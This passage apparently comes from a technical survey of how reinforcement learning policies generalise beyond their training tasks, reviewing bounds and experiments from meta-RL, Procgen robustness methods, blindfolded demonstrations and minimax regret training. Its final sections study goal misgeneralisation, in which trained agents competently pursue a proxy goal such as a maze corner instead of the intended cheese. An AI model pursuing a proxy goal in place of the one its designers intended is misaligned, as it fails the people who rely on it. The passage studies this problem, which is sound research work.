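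A real test would check whether the policy has less regret on held-out tasks that are closer to a training task. For SMAX, distances calculated from the published task lists put six of the seven held-out battles within 0.17 of a training battle. The seventh, in which 13 soldiers face 15, is 0.51 away. The bound would gain some support if networks did much worse on that battle than on the other six, but the paper reports only averages over all seven.

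### Smoothing the training tasks into a density

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) fills the gaps between training tasks with new tasks. It assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from p and that each task can be described by a list of numbers. Its method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bell-shaped distribution around each training task and averages these distributions to estimate p. The policy then trains on tasks drawn from this estimate.

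Unlike a plain list of training tasks, the smoothed estimate can get as close to a continuous prior as we like, given enough tasks. If a policy is optimal for the estimate, its regret under p is at most

2 · G · TV(p, estimate).

The factor of 2 arises because the policy may do worse under p than under the estimate, while the best policy for p may do better. The regret here is relative to the policy with the highest average return under p. That policy still has to find out which task it is in. In one of their examples, a robot searches for a goal hidden on a half-circle. Even a perfectly trained robot has to search, so it has regret compared with a policy that knows where the goal is. Hidaoui and colleagues compare with the best policy for each task, so their ε can include this unavoidable regret.

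Rimon and colleagues prove that, with n training tasks in d dimensions and the best choice of width for the bell shapes, the regret is at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(α/(2α + d))

with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The exponent α is at most 1 and describes how gradually the prior's density changes, with α = 1 for a density whose slope is limited. The constant grows in proportion to the number of steps and also depends on the size of the task space. If α = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the limit takes 8 times as many tasks in one dimension, 128 times as many in five and 4,096 times as many in ten.

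This result needs a gradually changing prior, but it doesn't assume that similar tasks give similar returns. It also needs a way to create any task from its description, because the policy has to practise on the new tasks. This is possible with a good simulator but not with a collection of recorded games.

The dimension can be large if the description lists every transition and cost probability. With 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs, the description has 480 numbers. If the tasks vary in only a few directions, one can find these with principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, and estimate the density there. Rimon and colleagues prove a version of the bound whose exponent depends on the smaller dimension. This version has an extra term for the compression error, and to control that term they have to assume that similar descriptions give similar transitions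 and costs.

Smoothing is unnecessary when the number of possible tasks is finite, because the policy can train on each task in proportion to how often it came up. For 1,000 tasks with total costs between 0 and 1, their bound becomes informative after about 8,100 draws. The coverage bound is useful after 3,000 draws if the tasks are equally likely. Unlike their bound, though, it doesn't allow for errors in the training proportions, and those errors can lead to the wrong policy, as in the icy roads example.

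Rimon and colleagues tested the idea on the half-circle problem. They started from VariBAD, an existing algorithm that compresses what the agent has observed into a few numbers, and estimated a density over those numbers. A neural network then produced the rewards for new "dream" tasks drawn from that density. They ran each version 15 times and evaluated it on 50 new goals.

With 20 or 30 training tasks, adding dream tasks raised the average return on new goals, though the researchers call the improvement modest. With 10 tasks, both versions failed to generalise, and with 40, VariBAD was already close to optimal without dream tasks. Averaging existing tasks to create dream tasks worked less well, perhaps because the average of two points on a half-circle lies inside it, where there are no goals. The proof does not cover these experiments, because the network's rewards can be wrong and the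 training algorithm does not find the exact best policy.

Later work reduces the dependence on dimension or reaches beyond the training range. In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) study tasks made up of several independent parts, such as a series of rooms with a goal hidden in each. When a separate density is estimated for each part, the exponent depends on the dimension of one part, and the number of parts only multiplies the limit. For five rooms with one unknown number each, halving the limit takes 8 times as many tasks instead of 128. In tests with four and five rooms, a version of VariBAD that predicted only the steps around the current one earned more reward than the original, which predicts the whole run. This supports treating the rooms separately, but it doesn't test how the number of training tasks should grow.

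Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, create tasks outside the training range by pushing the numerical descriptions of training tasks away from their average. Several learned models then predict what would happen in each new task, and the policy learns less from steps where the models disagree. On eight families of simulated robot tasks, the method had a higher average return outside the training range than five earlier methods. Jeong and colleagues assume that unfamiliar tasks tend to lie further from the average than training tasks do. The method kept its advantage on one benchmark where their checks did not confirm this assumption, so the assumption may not fully explain why the method works.

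### Predicting when a skill helps

A similar bound applies to AI agents that can use written instructions called skills. In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict how much a skill will change an agent's chance of success on a new task. They run the agent on past tasks with and without the skill, then average the gains over the past tasks most similar to the new one.

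Their smoothness assumption allows the gains on two tasks to differ by up to L times the distance between them, plus an extra residual term for whatever the distance misses. For example, two questions may be about the same medical quantity, one about its definition and the other about converting its units. A calculator skill may help only with the conversion. A better measure of similarity might reduce the residual, but more past tasks can't.

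To get a rate, Xu and colleagues assume that past tasks occur near every task the agent may face. For any possible new task, the probability that a random past task lies within distance u must be at least a · u^ν, where a is a constant and ν acts as the dimension. Then, with n past tasks and an average over the k nearest, the error due to distance is at most

L · (2k/(a · n))^(1/ν)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/4). With L = a = 1, n = 1,000 and k = 20, this is 0.04 in one dimension, 0.2 in two and 0.53 in five. The past and new tasks may come from different distributions, but the condition fails if the new distribution includes a region with no past tasks. The total error also includes the residual and the noise from running each past task only a few times.

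Xu and colleagues tested the method on 4,825 tasks from five benchmarks, with three language models as agents. In their main setting, the method averages over 6 past tasks, and two of the models ran most tasks only once in each condition. The noise term alone is then at least 1.1, and since no gain can exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. The researchers use it only to explain the trade-offs.

The method still raised success by an average of 4.3 percentage points over using skills just as often but at random. Of those points, 3.7 came from using skills more in some groups of tasks than in others, and only 0.6 from choosing between tasks in the same group. The evidence that similarity between individual tasks helps is therefore weak. The exception is ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, where choosing within groups added 4.4 points.

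### When similar-looking tasks behave differently

Hidaoui and colleagues warn that the smoothness assumption may fail for tasks with abrupt structural differences. For example, if two mazes differ only by a wall that blocks the only route to the exit, a policy that solves one maze may score 0 in the other. An unfamiliar prompt format can have the same effect.

Changing the distance doesn't remove this difficulty. The transition-and-reward distance between the mazes is very large, because one move leads to a different place, so the bound is valid but usually vacuous. If we count the walls that differ, the mazes are close, but L has to be large enough to allow for losing all the return when one wall moves. Even if most single-wall changes in a large collection of mazes are harmless, L has to be large enough for the worst one.

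L is also hard to know. Comparing returns on pairs of tasks gives only a lower limit on L, because a policy or pair that nobody tried may differ more. A safe value from theory can be very large. For a distance based on task parameters, Hidaoui and colleagues show that a sufficient L is

L_R/(1 − γ) + γ · L_P · R_max/(1 − γ)²,

where L_R and L_P limit how fast the rewards and the transition probabilities change with distance. Suppose friction runs from 0 to 1, rewards don't depend on it, and changing it over the whole range moves any transition probability by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, L is 990. We would then need 10 evenly spaced training values before the bound was informative at all, and about 100 to bring the penalty down to a tenth of the return range.

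Some distances count differences that don't matter. A distance based on screen images would count a change of colour that a policy can learn to ignore. The transition-and-reward distance counts differences in states that a policy never visits. Cho and colleagues construct a family of tasks that differ as much as possible in one unreachable state, although the policy's return is the same in all of them.

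Any ordinary distance is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two tasks is better to train on. Cho and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two policies. One policy scores 10 on the first task and 5 on the second, while the other scores 0 on the first and 8 on the second. Moving from the first task to the second lowers a policy's score by at most 5, but moving the other way can lower it by 8. If we can accept a loss of 6, we should train on the first task.

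Cho and colleagues therefore measure dissimilarity by the loss in performance. They run the controllers that training might produce on both tasks and take the largest drop. This avoids choosing a distance, but it requires running the controllers on the target task, which gives their returns there directly, without a bound. To cover all the tasks between the ones they have run, they still need a limit on how quickly performance changes from task to task.

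## Training policies to ignore irrelevant differences between tasks

Two game levels can look completely different but need the same moves. A policy that ignores appearance gets the same return on both, so it only has to train on one. This holds even if returns don't change gradually with distance between tasks, provided that the tasks share one underlying problem and the policy ignores appearance on uncovered tasks as well as covered ones.

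### Renderings of one problem

In Xie and colleagues' model, the underlying state is everything that matters for play, such as the positions of the character, the coins and the obstacles. A rendering function turns this state into the image that the policy receives, with a particular background, colour scheme and drawing style. Tasks differ only in their rendering function and share the same rewards, transitions and starting states. The proof requires every rendering function to give different states different images, a condition that would fail if fog hid the coin on some levels.

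The robustness measure R is the most that a policy's action probabilities can differ between two renderings of the same underlying state, measured by total variation distance over all states and all pairs of renderings. (It is unrelated to R(i), the return on task i.) If R = 0, the policy ignores appearance altogether. Suppose that in one state a policy moves right with probability 0.9 against a red background and 0.6 against a cyan one, and otherwise moves left. The distance for that state is 0.3, so R is at least 0.3.

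### The bound, term by term

Training changes a policy through many small updates, so Xie and colleagues compare an old policy with the new one that an update produces. Their lower bound on the new policy's full return is

L − C_D · D − C_old · R_old − C_new · R_new − 2 · r_max · (1 − M)/(1 − γ).

- L estimates the new policy's training return from the old policy's experience. It is the old policy's training return plus an estimate of the gain from the new policy's choices in the states that the old policy visits.
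- D is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities on the training tasks. A large update makes L less reliable, because the new policy will visit different states.
- R_old and R_new are the two policies' robustness measures.
- The last term is the basic coverage penalty in Xie and Zhang's form.

The R terms come from the step in the proof that handles uncovered tasks. This step bounds how much the update changes behaviour under renderings absent from training by comparing them with training renderings. The new policy's behaviour differs between the two kinds of rendering by at most R_new, the update changes behaviour on training renderings by D on average, and the old policy's behaviour differs between the two kinds by at most R_old. A further correction, also proportional to R_old, accounts for the old policy visiting different states under different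 renderings.

The multipliers C_old and C_new both contain the factor 1 − M, so sensitivity to appearance doesn't lower the floor if training covers every rendering. Otherwise, the multipliers can be very large. With γ = 0.999, M near zero and an update that changes action probabilities by at most 0.1, C_old is about 80 million times the largest advantage on an uncovered task. (An action's advantage is how much more return it leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same state.) An R_old of 0.01 would then lower the floor by 800,000 times that largest advantage.

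### What the theorem leaves unexplained

If R = 0 for both policies, the new policy behaves identically under every rendering of the problem. Rewards and transitions are also the same in every task, so the policy's returns on all tasks are equal, J_train = J_all, and the true loss is zero. The theorem still subtracts the full coverage penalty. Even if CoinRun's levels differed only in appearance, a perfectly robust agent would get the same penalty of about 20,000 points.

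The R terms are also unnecessary. We can apply the basic coverage bound directly to the new policy, which limits how far its full return can fall below its training return. By a standard lemma, which Xie and colleagues also use, this training return is at least L minus a multiple of D. Together, these bounds give their theorem without R_old or R_new, and with a smaller multiplier on D. The resulting lower bound is always at least as high as theirs, and it is the same whether the policy ignores appearance or changes its behaviour with every new background.

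Xie and colleagues say they have proved that robustness to irrelevant features leads to better generalisation. They also say they aimed only to show how robustness can contribute, not to find the tightest bound. The theorem is valid, but reducing R raises its lower bound only because the proof subtracts the R terms unnecessarily. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a more robust policy to do better on new tasks.

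Xie and Zhang have a similar theorem about the training return. Their penalty combines the size of the update with two measures of how much the old and new policies' actions vary between training tasks that share an underlying state. The older result they build on already gives a lower bound for each training task. Averaging those bounds gives a bound whose only penalty is for the size of the update, so the two measures of variation again make the theorem's bound weaker.

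### A bound that vanishes when R is zero

A direct argument does show why robustness helps. Imagine two copies of one policy playing the same underlying problem under different renderings. Pair up their random choices so that they take the same action as often as possible. Whenever they are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most R. Until that first happens, they visit the same states and collect the same rewards. From then on, their returns can differ by at most G, discounted by the number of steps already played. Adding up the chances of a first disagreement at each step, the two returns differ on average by at most

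R · G/(1 − γ + γR).

This is 0 when R = 0 and G when R = 1. J_train and J_new are averages of returns under different renderings, so they can't differ by more than this either, and the identity behind the coverage bound gives

J_train − J_all ≤ (1 − M) · R · G/(1 − γ + γR).

The new limit is never worse than (1 − M) · G, but it is much better only when R is very small.

| R | Limit as a share of G, γ = 0.99 | Limit as a share of G, γ = 0.999 |
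|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99% |

These figures are for M near zero. They are pessimistic because the argument allows for one different action to lose all the remaining reward, when it usually does little harm.

Robustness also helps when tasks differ in more than appearance. Suppose a game has 100 layouts and 10 visual themes, and all combinations are equally likely. If training uses 80 layouts with one theme each, it covers 80 of 1,000 combinations, so M = 0.08 and the basic penalty is 0.92 · G. If we know that the policy ignores themes, each training level covers its layout in all ten themes, so the covered mass is effectively 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0.2 · G.

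If the policy receives the coordinates of objects instead of an image, R is 0 by construction. R is much harder to establish for a policy that learns from images, because it is a maximum over all renderings, including those outside S. Such a policy can be perfectly consistent on the training renderings and still react to a new one.

### Two agents that disturb each other

Xie and Zhang want to penalise a policy directly for acting differently under two renderings of one state. The training program receives only one image of each state and can't produce the others, so they use a second agent as a substitute.

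Each agent has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a policy network, which turns those numbers into action probabilities. One round of training for agent 1 goes as follows:

1. Agent 1 plays the training levels, and the program calculates the usual PPO loss from its experience.
2. Both encoders process agent 1's images, giving two encodings of each image.
3. The program feeds both encodings to agent 1's policy network and measures the KL divergence between the resulting action probabilities. This is agent 1's own disturbance.
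4. It does the same with agent 2's policy network to get the opponent's disturbance.
5. It adds agent 1's own disturbance to the PPO loss and subtracts the opponent's.
6. It adjusts both encoders and agent 1's policy network to reduce the total, leaving agent 2's policy network unchanged.

The agents then swap roles. Training therefore pushes agent 1 to act consistently whichever encoder it uses, while the encoders change in ways that disturb agent 2's policy. This is meant to make both policy networks rely only on what matters in the game. But the method compares two encodings of the same image, not two renderings of the same state. The encodings may differ in how they represent an enemy's position just as easily as in how they represent the background, and a low disturbance doesn't imply a low R.

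The CoinRun and BigFish scores quoted earlier come from these experiments, in which agents trained on 500 levels for 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual number. The table gives the test scores for all eight games, averaged over all of training and three random seeds. DAAC is an earlier method that uses separate networks to choose actions and to predict future rewards.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | Adversarial, agent 1 | Adversarial, agent 2 |
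|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 | 8.12 |
| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 | 7.97 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 | 4.27 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 | 4.52 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 | 6.80 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 | 8.05 |
| Mean | 2.87 | 2.53 | 5.45 | 5.51 |

The mean nearly doubled, but about 70% of the improvement came from BigFish and FruitBot. The method made no difference in Dodgeball, lowered the score in CaveFlyer, and did no better than DAAC in CoinRun. Averaging over all of training also favours a method that learns quickly, even if a slower one would eventually catch up.

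It is unclear how much of the gain comes from robustness. The method also improved training scores, and a higher J_train can raise J_all without changing the gap between them. In addition, both agents in the adversarial pair collect experience, and Xie and Zhang did not compare the pair with a single PPO agent given twice the resources.

### Two agents that copy each other

Xie and colleagues' second method, mutual distillation, is simpler. Two agents start with different random parameters and collect their own experience. Each agent's loss is its PPO loss plus the KL divergence between the two agents' action probabilities on that agent's images. Training reduces the average of the two losses, so each agent learns from its own rewards while its action probabilities move towards the other's.

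The paper explains the idea with a coin-collecting game. In agent A's experience, the coin is always on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan, so agent A may learn to use the colour to decide which way to go. In agent B's experience, the coin can be on either side of either background, so agent A's rule fails there. Making the two agents agree should push agent A towards looking for the coin.

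This explanation depends on the agents having different experience. In the Procgen experiments, both agents train on the same 500 levels, and their experience differs only because of random starting parameters and random play. If the background colour matches the right move on all 500 levels, both agents can learn the same false rule and agree perfectly. Two copies of the always-left policy from the basic derivation would have no distillation loss.

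Xie and colleagues report that mutual distillation beat PPO on test levels in every game, with the same number of levels, steps and seeds as in the adversarial experiments. It also beat PPO with two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and L2 regularisation. The gains were largest in BigFish, Dodgeball and FruitBot. The adversarial method didn't help in Dodgeball, and neither paper's theory predicts this difference.

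The benefit is also less consistent with another base algorithm. Adding mutual distillation to Simple Policy Optimization, an alternative to PPO, raised the test score from 1.0 to 4.6 in BigFish, from 1.6 to 4.7 in Dodgeball and from 6.1 to 8.7 in StarPilot. In FruitBot the score fell from 2.3 to 1.1, although the results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

In the first of two further experiments that help explain the gains, the researchers froze the encoders of trained PPO and distilled agents and trained new policies on top of them in BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball and FruitBot. The policies that used the distilled encoders did better on test levels, so at least part of the benefit comes from how the encoder represents the image. That representation might leave out irrelevant features, or it might just describe the relevant ones better.

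Mutual distillation uses extra resources because it trains two agents, so the second experiment compared it with a single PPO agent that had twice the parameters, batch size and experience. The PPO agent still scored lower on test levels in BigFish, Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot. In FruitBot, it had almost caught up on the training levels by the end of training but remained far behind on the test levels. The FruitBot result is the best evidence in either paper that such methods reduce the gap itself, because the two methods had about the same J_train and M but different J_all.

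### Reading the robustness table

Xie and colleagues tested sensitivity to appearance by passing each frame through 100 randomly initialised convolutional layers, which scramble an image's colours and textures but leave most of its layout in place. They then compared the agent's action probabilities on the original and scrambled frames.

Some of the published values are above 12. These are KL divergences, which have no upper limit, rather than values of R, which is a total variation distance and can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality converts them into upper bounds on the average total variation distance. The last column of the table gives these bounds for the distilled agents.

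| Game | KL divergence, PPO | KL divergence, distilled | Limit on average total variation, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 1.38 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BossFight | 8.19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Jumper | 10.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| FruitBot | 6.41 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| CaveFlyer | 8.60 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Maze | 5.79 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Miner | 12.44 | 2.08 | 1 (no information) |

The distilled agents are clearly less sensitive to this kind of scrambling, and were also less sensitive to changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. We can't get R from the table, though, because R is a maximum over states and renderings and the table reports averages. Scrambled frames also look unlike anything in the games, so an agent might react to them strongly and still treat all real levels alike.

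Even the best result would be far too weak for a useful guarantee. If R were 0.16 in Heist, the direct bound at γ = 0.999 would allow returns to differ by 99% of G. A low R isn't evidence of skill either, since an agent that presses buttons at random has R = 0.

And because Procgen levels also differ in layout, an agent with R = 0 could still get lost in an unfamiliar maze.

### Demonstrators who know less

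When layouts vary, a policy can generalise by learning to explore in a way that works in any layout. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) study this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* for behavioural cloning, where a program learns by copying recorded demonstrations instead of from rewards. They hide part of the task from the human demonstrator.

A demonstrator who can see a whole maze takes the shortest path, so their first turn depends on that maze's layout. A program that copies these choices on 200 mazes may memorise them. A demonstrator who can see only the squares around the character has to search, which also works in other mazes. Both sets of recordings contain the full image, so they differ only in how the demonstrator behaves.

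Their bound limits how far the copied policy falls short of the best policy for each task, on average over the task distribution. Up to constant factors and smaller terms, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the shortfall is at most

G · H · [e_demo + e_copy + √(I · A · ln(A/δ)/m) + ln(K · m/δ)/n].

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of available actions and K the number of policies that the program could choose from. There are m training tasks with n demonstrations each, and returns run from 0 to G. The terms in the brackets are:

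- e_demo, how often the demonstrator's choice differs from the best policy's;
- e_copy, how often the program fails to reproduce a demonstrated action;
- the cost of generalising to new tasks, where I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases their choices on;
- the cost of learning the demonstrator's behaviour within each training task from a limited number of recordings.

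Dividing I by some factor lowers the third term as much as multiplying m by that factor. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely mazes. A demonstrator who acts on complete knowledge of the maze has I = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If a blindfolded demonstrator learns only which of ten equally large groups the maze belongs to, I = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This reduction in I lowers the third term as much as training on three times as many mazes.

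The blindfold could raise e_demo, since the demonstrator no longer knows the best route. Zisselman and colleagues point out that this needn't matter when the only reward is for finishing, because a slow route that always succeeds earns as much as a fast one. They argue that in other cases the increase is small if the demonstrator makes the best possible use of what they can see.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way given the same history, and that the set of policies includes one that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. The bound is also very loose. With 200 mazes, 500 steps, four actions, I = 1, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, the third term alone allows a shortfall of 148 · G. Reducing that term to G would take about 4.4 million mazes. The theorem shows which quantities could matter but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

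### Mazes and pegs

The researchers first tested the idea on Procgen's Maze and Heist games, with 20 successful human demonstrations on each of 200 easy levels. They trained one policy to copy blindfolded players and another to copy fully informed players, and both came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the first policy's score kept rising during training, while the second's fell slightly. The results are averages over ten seeds.

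Blindfolded players took longer routes in Maze, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 28.6 for players without blindfolds, so their recordings contained more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the other policy 4,600 demonstrations instead of 2,000, enough to match the total number of steps, but it still overfitted.

They then had a robot arm insert pegs of ten different shapes into matching holes. Human operators controlled the arm using images from its cameras, and the blindfold hid the shape of the hole. With two to five training shapes and 400 demonstrations of each, copying blindfolded operators worked better on new shapes than copying operators without the blindfold. The advantage was larger with fewer training shapes.

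A further experiment replaced the mask with random noise of different strengths, using two shapes for training and two for testing.

| Blindfold | Operators' success | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
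| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

If we treat these four shapes as equally likely tasks, M is 0.5 in every row. Without a blindfold, J_train is 69% and J_all is about 44%, a loss of 25 points. With the mask, J_train is 96% and J_all is 97%, so there is no loss. The coverage bound allows a loss of up to 50 points in both cases.

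The mask also improved success on the training shapes by 25 to 29 points, so better generalisation to new shapes is only part of the effect. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that operators who can't see the hole have to correct small errors as they go, and that this helps the robot cope with changes in lighting and imprecise movements.

The shape of a hole is relevant because it determines how to turn the peg. So instead of lowering R, the blindfold replaces a method that depends on recognising the shape with a slower one that works for many shapes. The blindfold can also hide too much. At the strongest noise level, the operators failed 42% of the time, and the robot learned a poor method from them. The right blindfold differs from task to task, and the researchers leave open how to find it.

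### When ignoring a difference does harm

A feature that makes no difference in the training set may matter outside it. The always-left policy is consistent across A, B, C and D, so training for consistency would favour it over the policy that changes its choice on C and D, where pressing left fails. Xie and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that all tasks have the same rewards, which cannot be checked using data from A and B alone.

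Xie and Zhang illustrate the same problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching the exit and may pass through a red zone on the way. In one version of the maze, the agent loses 1 point for entering the zone, so it needs to know where the zone is. In the other, there is no penalty, and the agent can ignore the zone. Xie and Zhang conclude that an agent has to learn from the rewards which features are irrelevant. That works if both versions are in S. If the red zone is harmless in all the training mazes, the agent will learn from the rewards to ignore it, and will then walk through the red zone in mazes where there is a penalty.

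Ignoring differences can also interfere with training. Algorithms such as PPO learn to predict future rewards as well as to choose actions, often with one network for both. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that predicting rewards accurately takes more information than choosing good actions. For example, two levels may begin with the same jump, but if one is much longer, its discounted return is lower. A network that predicts both returns correctly has to tell the levels apart, perhaps by their backgrounds, and the policy may then depend on the backgrounds too.

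IDAAC uses separate networks for the policy and the value function, and trains the policy network to ignore irrelevant properties of the level. It set a record on Procgen at the time. Separating the networks may not be enough on its own. In Xie and Zhang's experiments, DAAC, which separates the networks but lacks this training, scored below PPO in five of the eight games.

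## Rare or uncovered tasks on which policies diverge

Two policies can do equally well on every training task and still behave very differently elsewhere, as the fixed-format and format-following policies do. This can also happen when training includes the tasks that separate two policies, but too rarely to affect the average much. Such tasks do little harm under p, where they carry little weight, but they may be common in the evaluation distribution.

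### A proxy goal that earns nearly full reward

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a policy that always heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but can call for different behaviour elsewhere. When the cheese is not in the corner, the corner policy still finds its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent on new tasks but acts as if it had a different goal.

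Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and a policy scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. A policy that goes to the cheese has an average training return of 1, and a policy that goes to the corner has 0.99. If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may produce either one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the corner policy's average return falls to 0.1.

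The coverage bound doesn't help here. If all the mazes are in S, then M = 1 and J_all = J_train = 0.99, which is correct. But the change from p to q makes mazes with the cheese elsewhere 90 times as likely in deployment as in training, which raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.9. To guarantee a deployment loss of at most 0.02 with the density-ratio bound, the policy's training return would have to be within about 0.0002 of the best return. If no training maze has the cheese elsewhere, even a perfect training return doesn't rule out the corner policy.

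### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of task, given a true goal and a proxy goal:

- On a non-distinguishing task, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- On a distinguishing task, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than Δ short of the best return for the true goal.

Distinguishing tasks have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment. All other tasks are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. There are finitely many tasks, states and actions, and the policy can observe which task it is in.

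The first theorem concerns ordinary training, whose objective is to maximise average return. If α is at most the training tolerance ε, some policy is within ε of the best training return but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than β · Δ short of the best true return. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing tasks and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average in training. The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but not whether training tends to produce one.

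The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, which looks for the policy whose largest regret on any task is as small as possible. It says that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return under any deployment distribution:

1. Since the policy can observe which task it is in, a single policy could be optimal on every task. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
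2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every task.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε, however the tasks are weighted.

In the maze example, the corner policy has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere and reachable. Minimax regret training with ε = 0.02 rules out this policy, whether such mazes make up 1% of training or one in a million. Any policy it allows scores at least 0.98 in deployment.

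The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so nobody has to identify it in advance. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. But the second theorem assumes most of what it concludes, since small regret on every task immediately implies good performance under any mix of tasks. The hard part is achieving small regret on tasks that almost never come up.

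In practice, a second program called the adversary searches for tasks on which the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the tasks the adversary finds always come within η of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. An adversary that can only produce mazes with the cheese in the corner finds no regret for the corner policy, although the true maximum is 1, so η = 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the rewards are correct on distinguishing tasks, which may not hold for the cases the designers overlooked.

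### Cheese, dishes and keys

The researchers tested these ideas in three simple maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the intended behaviour.

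| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. They had therefore learned to navigate, but towards the wrong goal. In earlier experiments with a modified CoinRun, Langosco and others found that a 2% share was enough to prevent this.

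One regret-based method, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains only on levels from it. The other, ACCEL, also edits these levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position, but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need the best achievable return on a level to calculate regret. The researchers estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever obtained on that level, and also computed it exactly with a path-finding algorithm written for each game.

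In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked with a 1% share, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every positive share tested. The adversaries usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would, as the theory predicts.

The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck. The highest return so far is then well below the best possible one, so the estimate of the agent's regret is too low and the adversary selects these levels too rarely. The wrong estimates seem to have hurt ACCEL more than PLR because editing levels gave ACCEL more freedom to follow them.

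When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the methods in the main experiments also failed. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still succeeded. This is good evidence that the range of levels the adversary can produce matters more than the training distribution. It also shows that the method depends on its designers to include the right kind of edit.

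Longer runs helped ordinary training a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a 0.1% share, the problem gradually disappeared after 200 million steps, which fits the first theorem if longer training lowers ε. With smaller shares, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. But regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step, because the adversary also has to try out levels.

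### Which goal an agent learns

The outcome depends on how conspicuous a feature is in the agent's observations, as well as on the share of distinguishing tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, the observations contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With only one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing tasks. Removing the extra copies made the dish less conspicuous without widening the gap between the two policies' training returns.

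Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue. They trained 108 agents in 8-by-8 mazes that each contained a single goal object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 then trained on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

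No training maze for these agents had two objects, so the training return does not determine which one an agent should choose. The agents' choices were still quite consistent. Object scores fitted to each agent's choices on some of the pairs predicted its more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also remained drawn to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.

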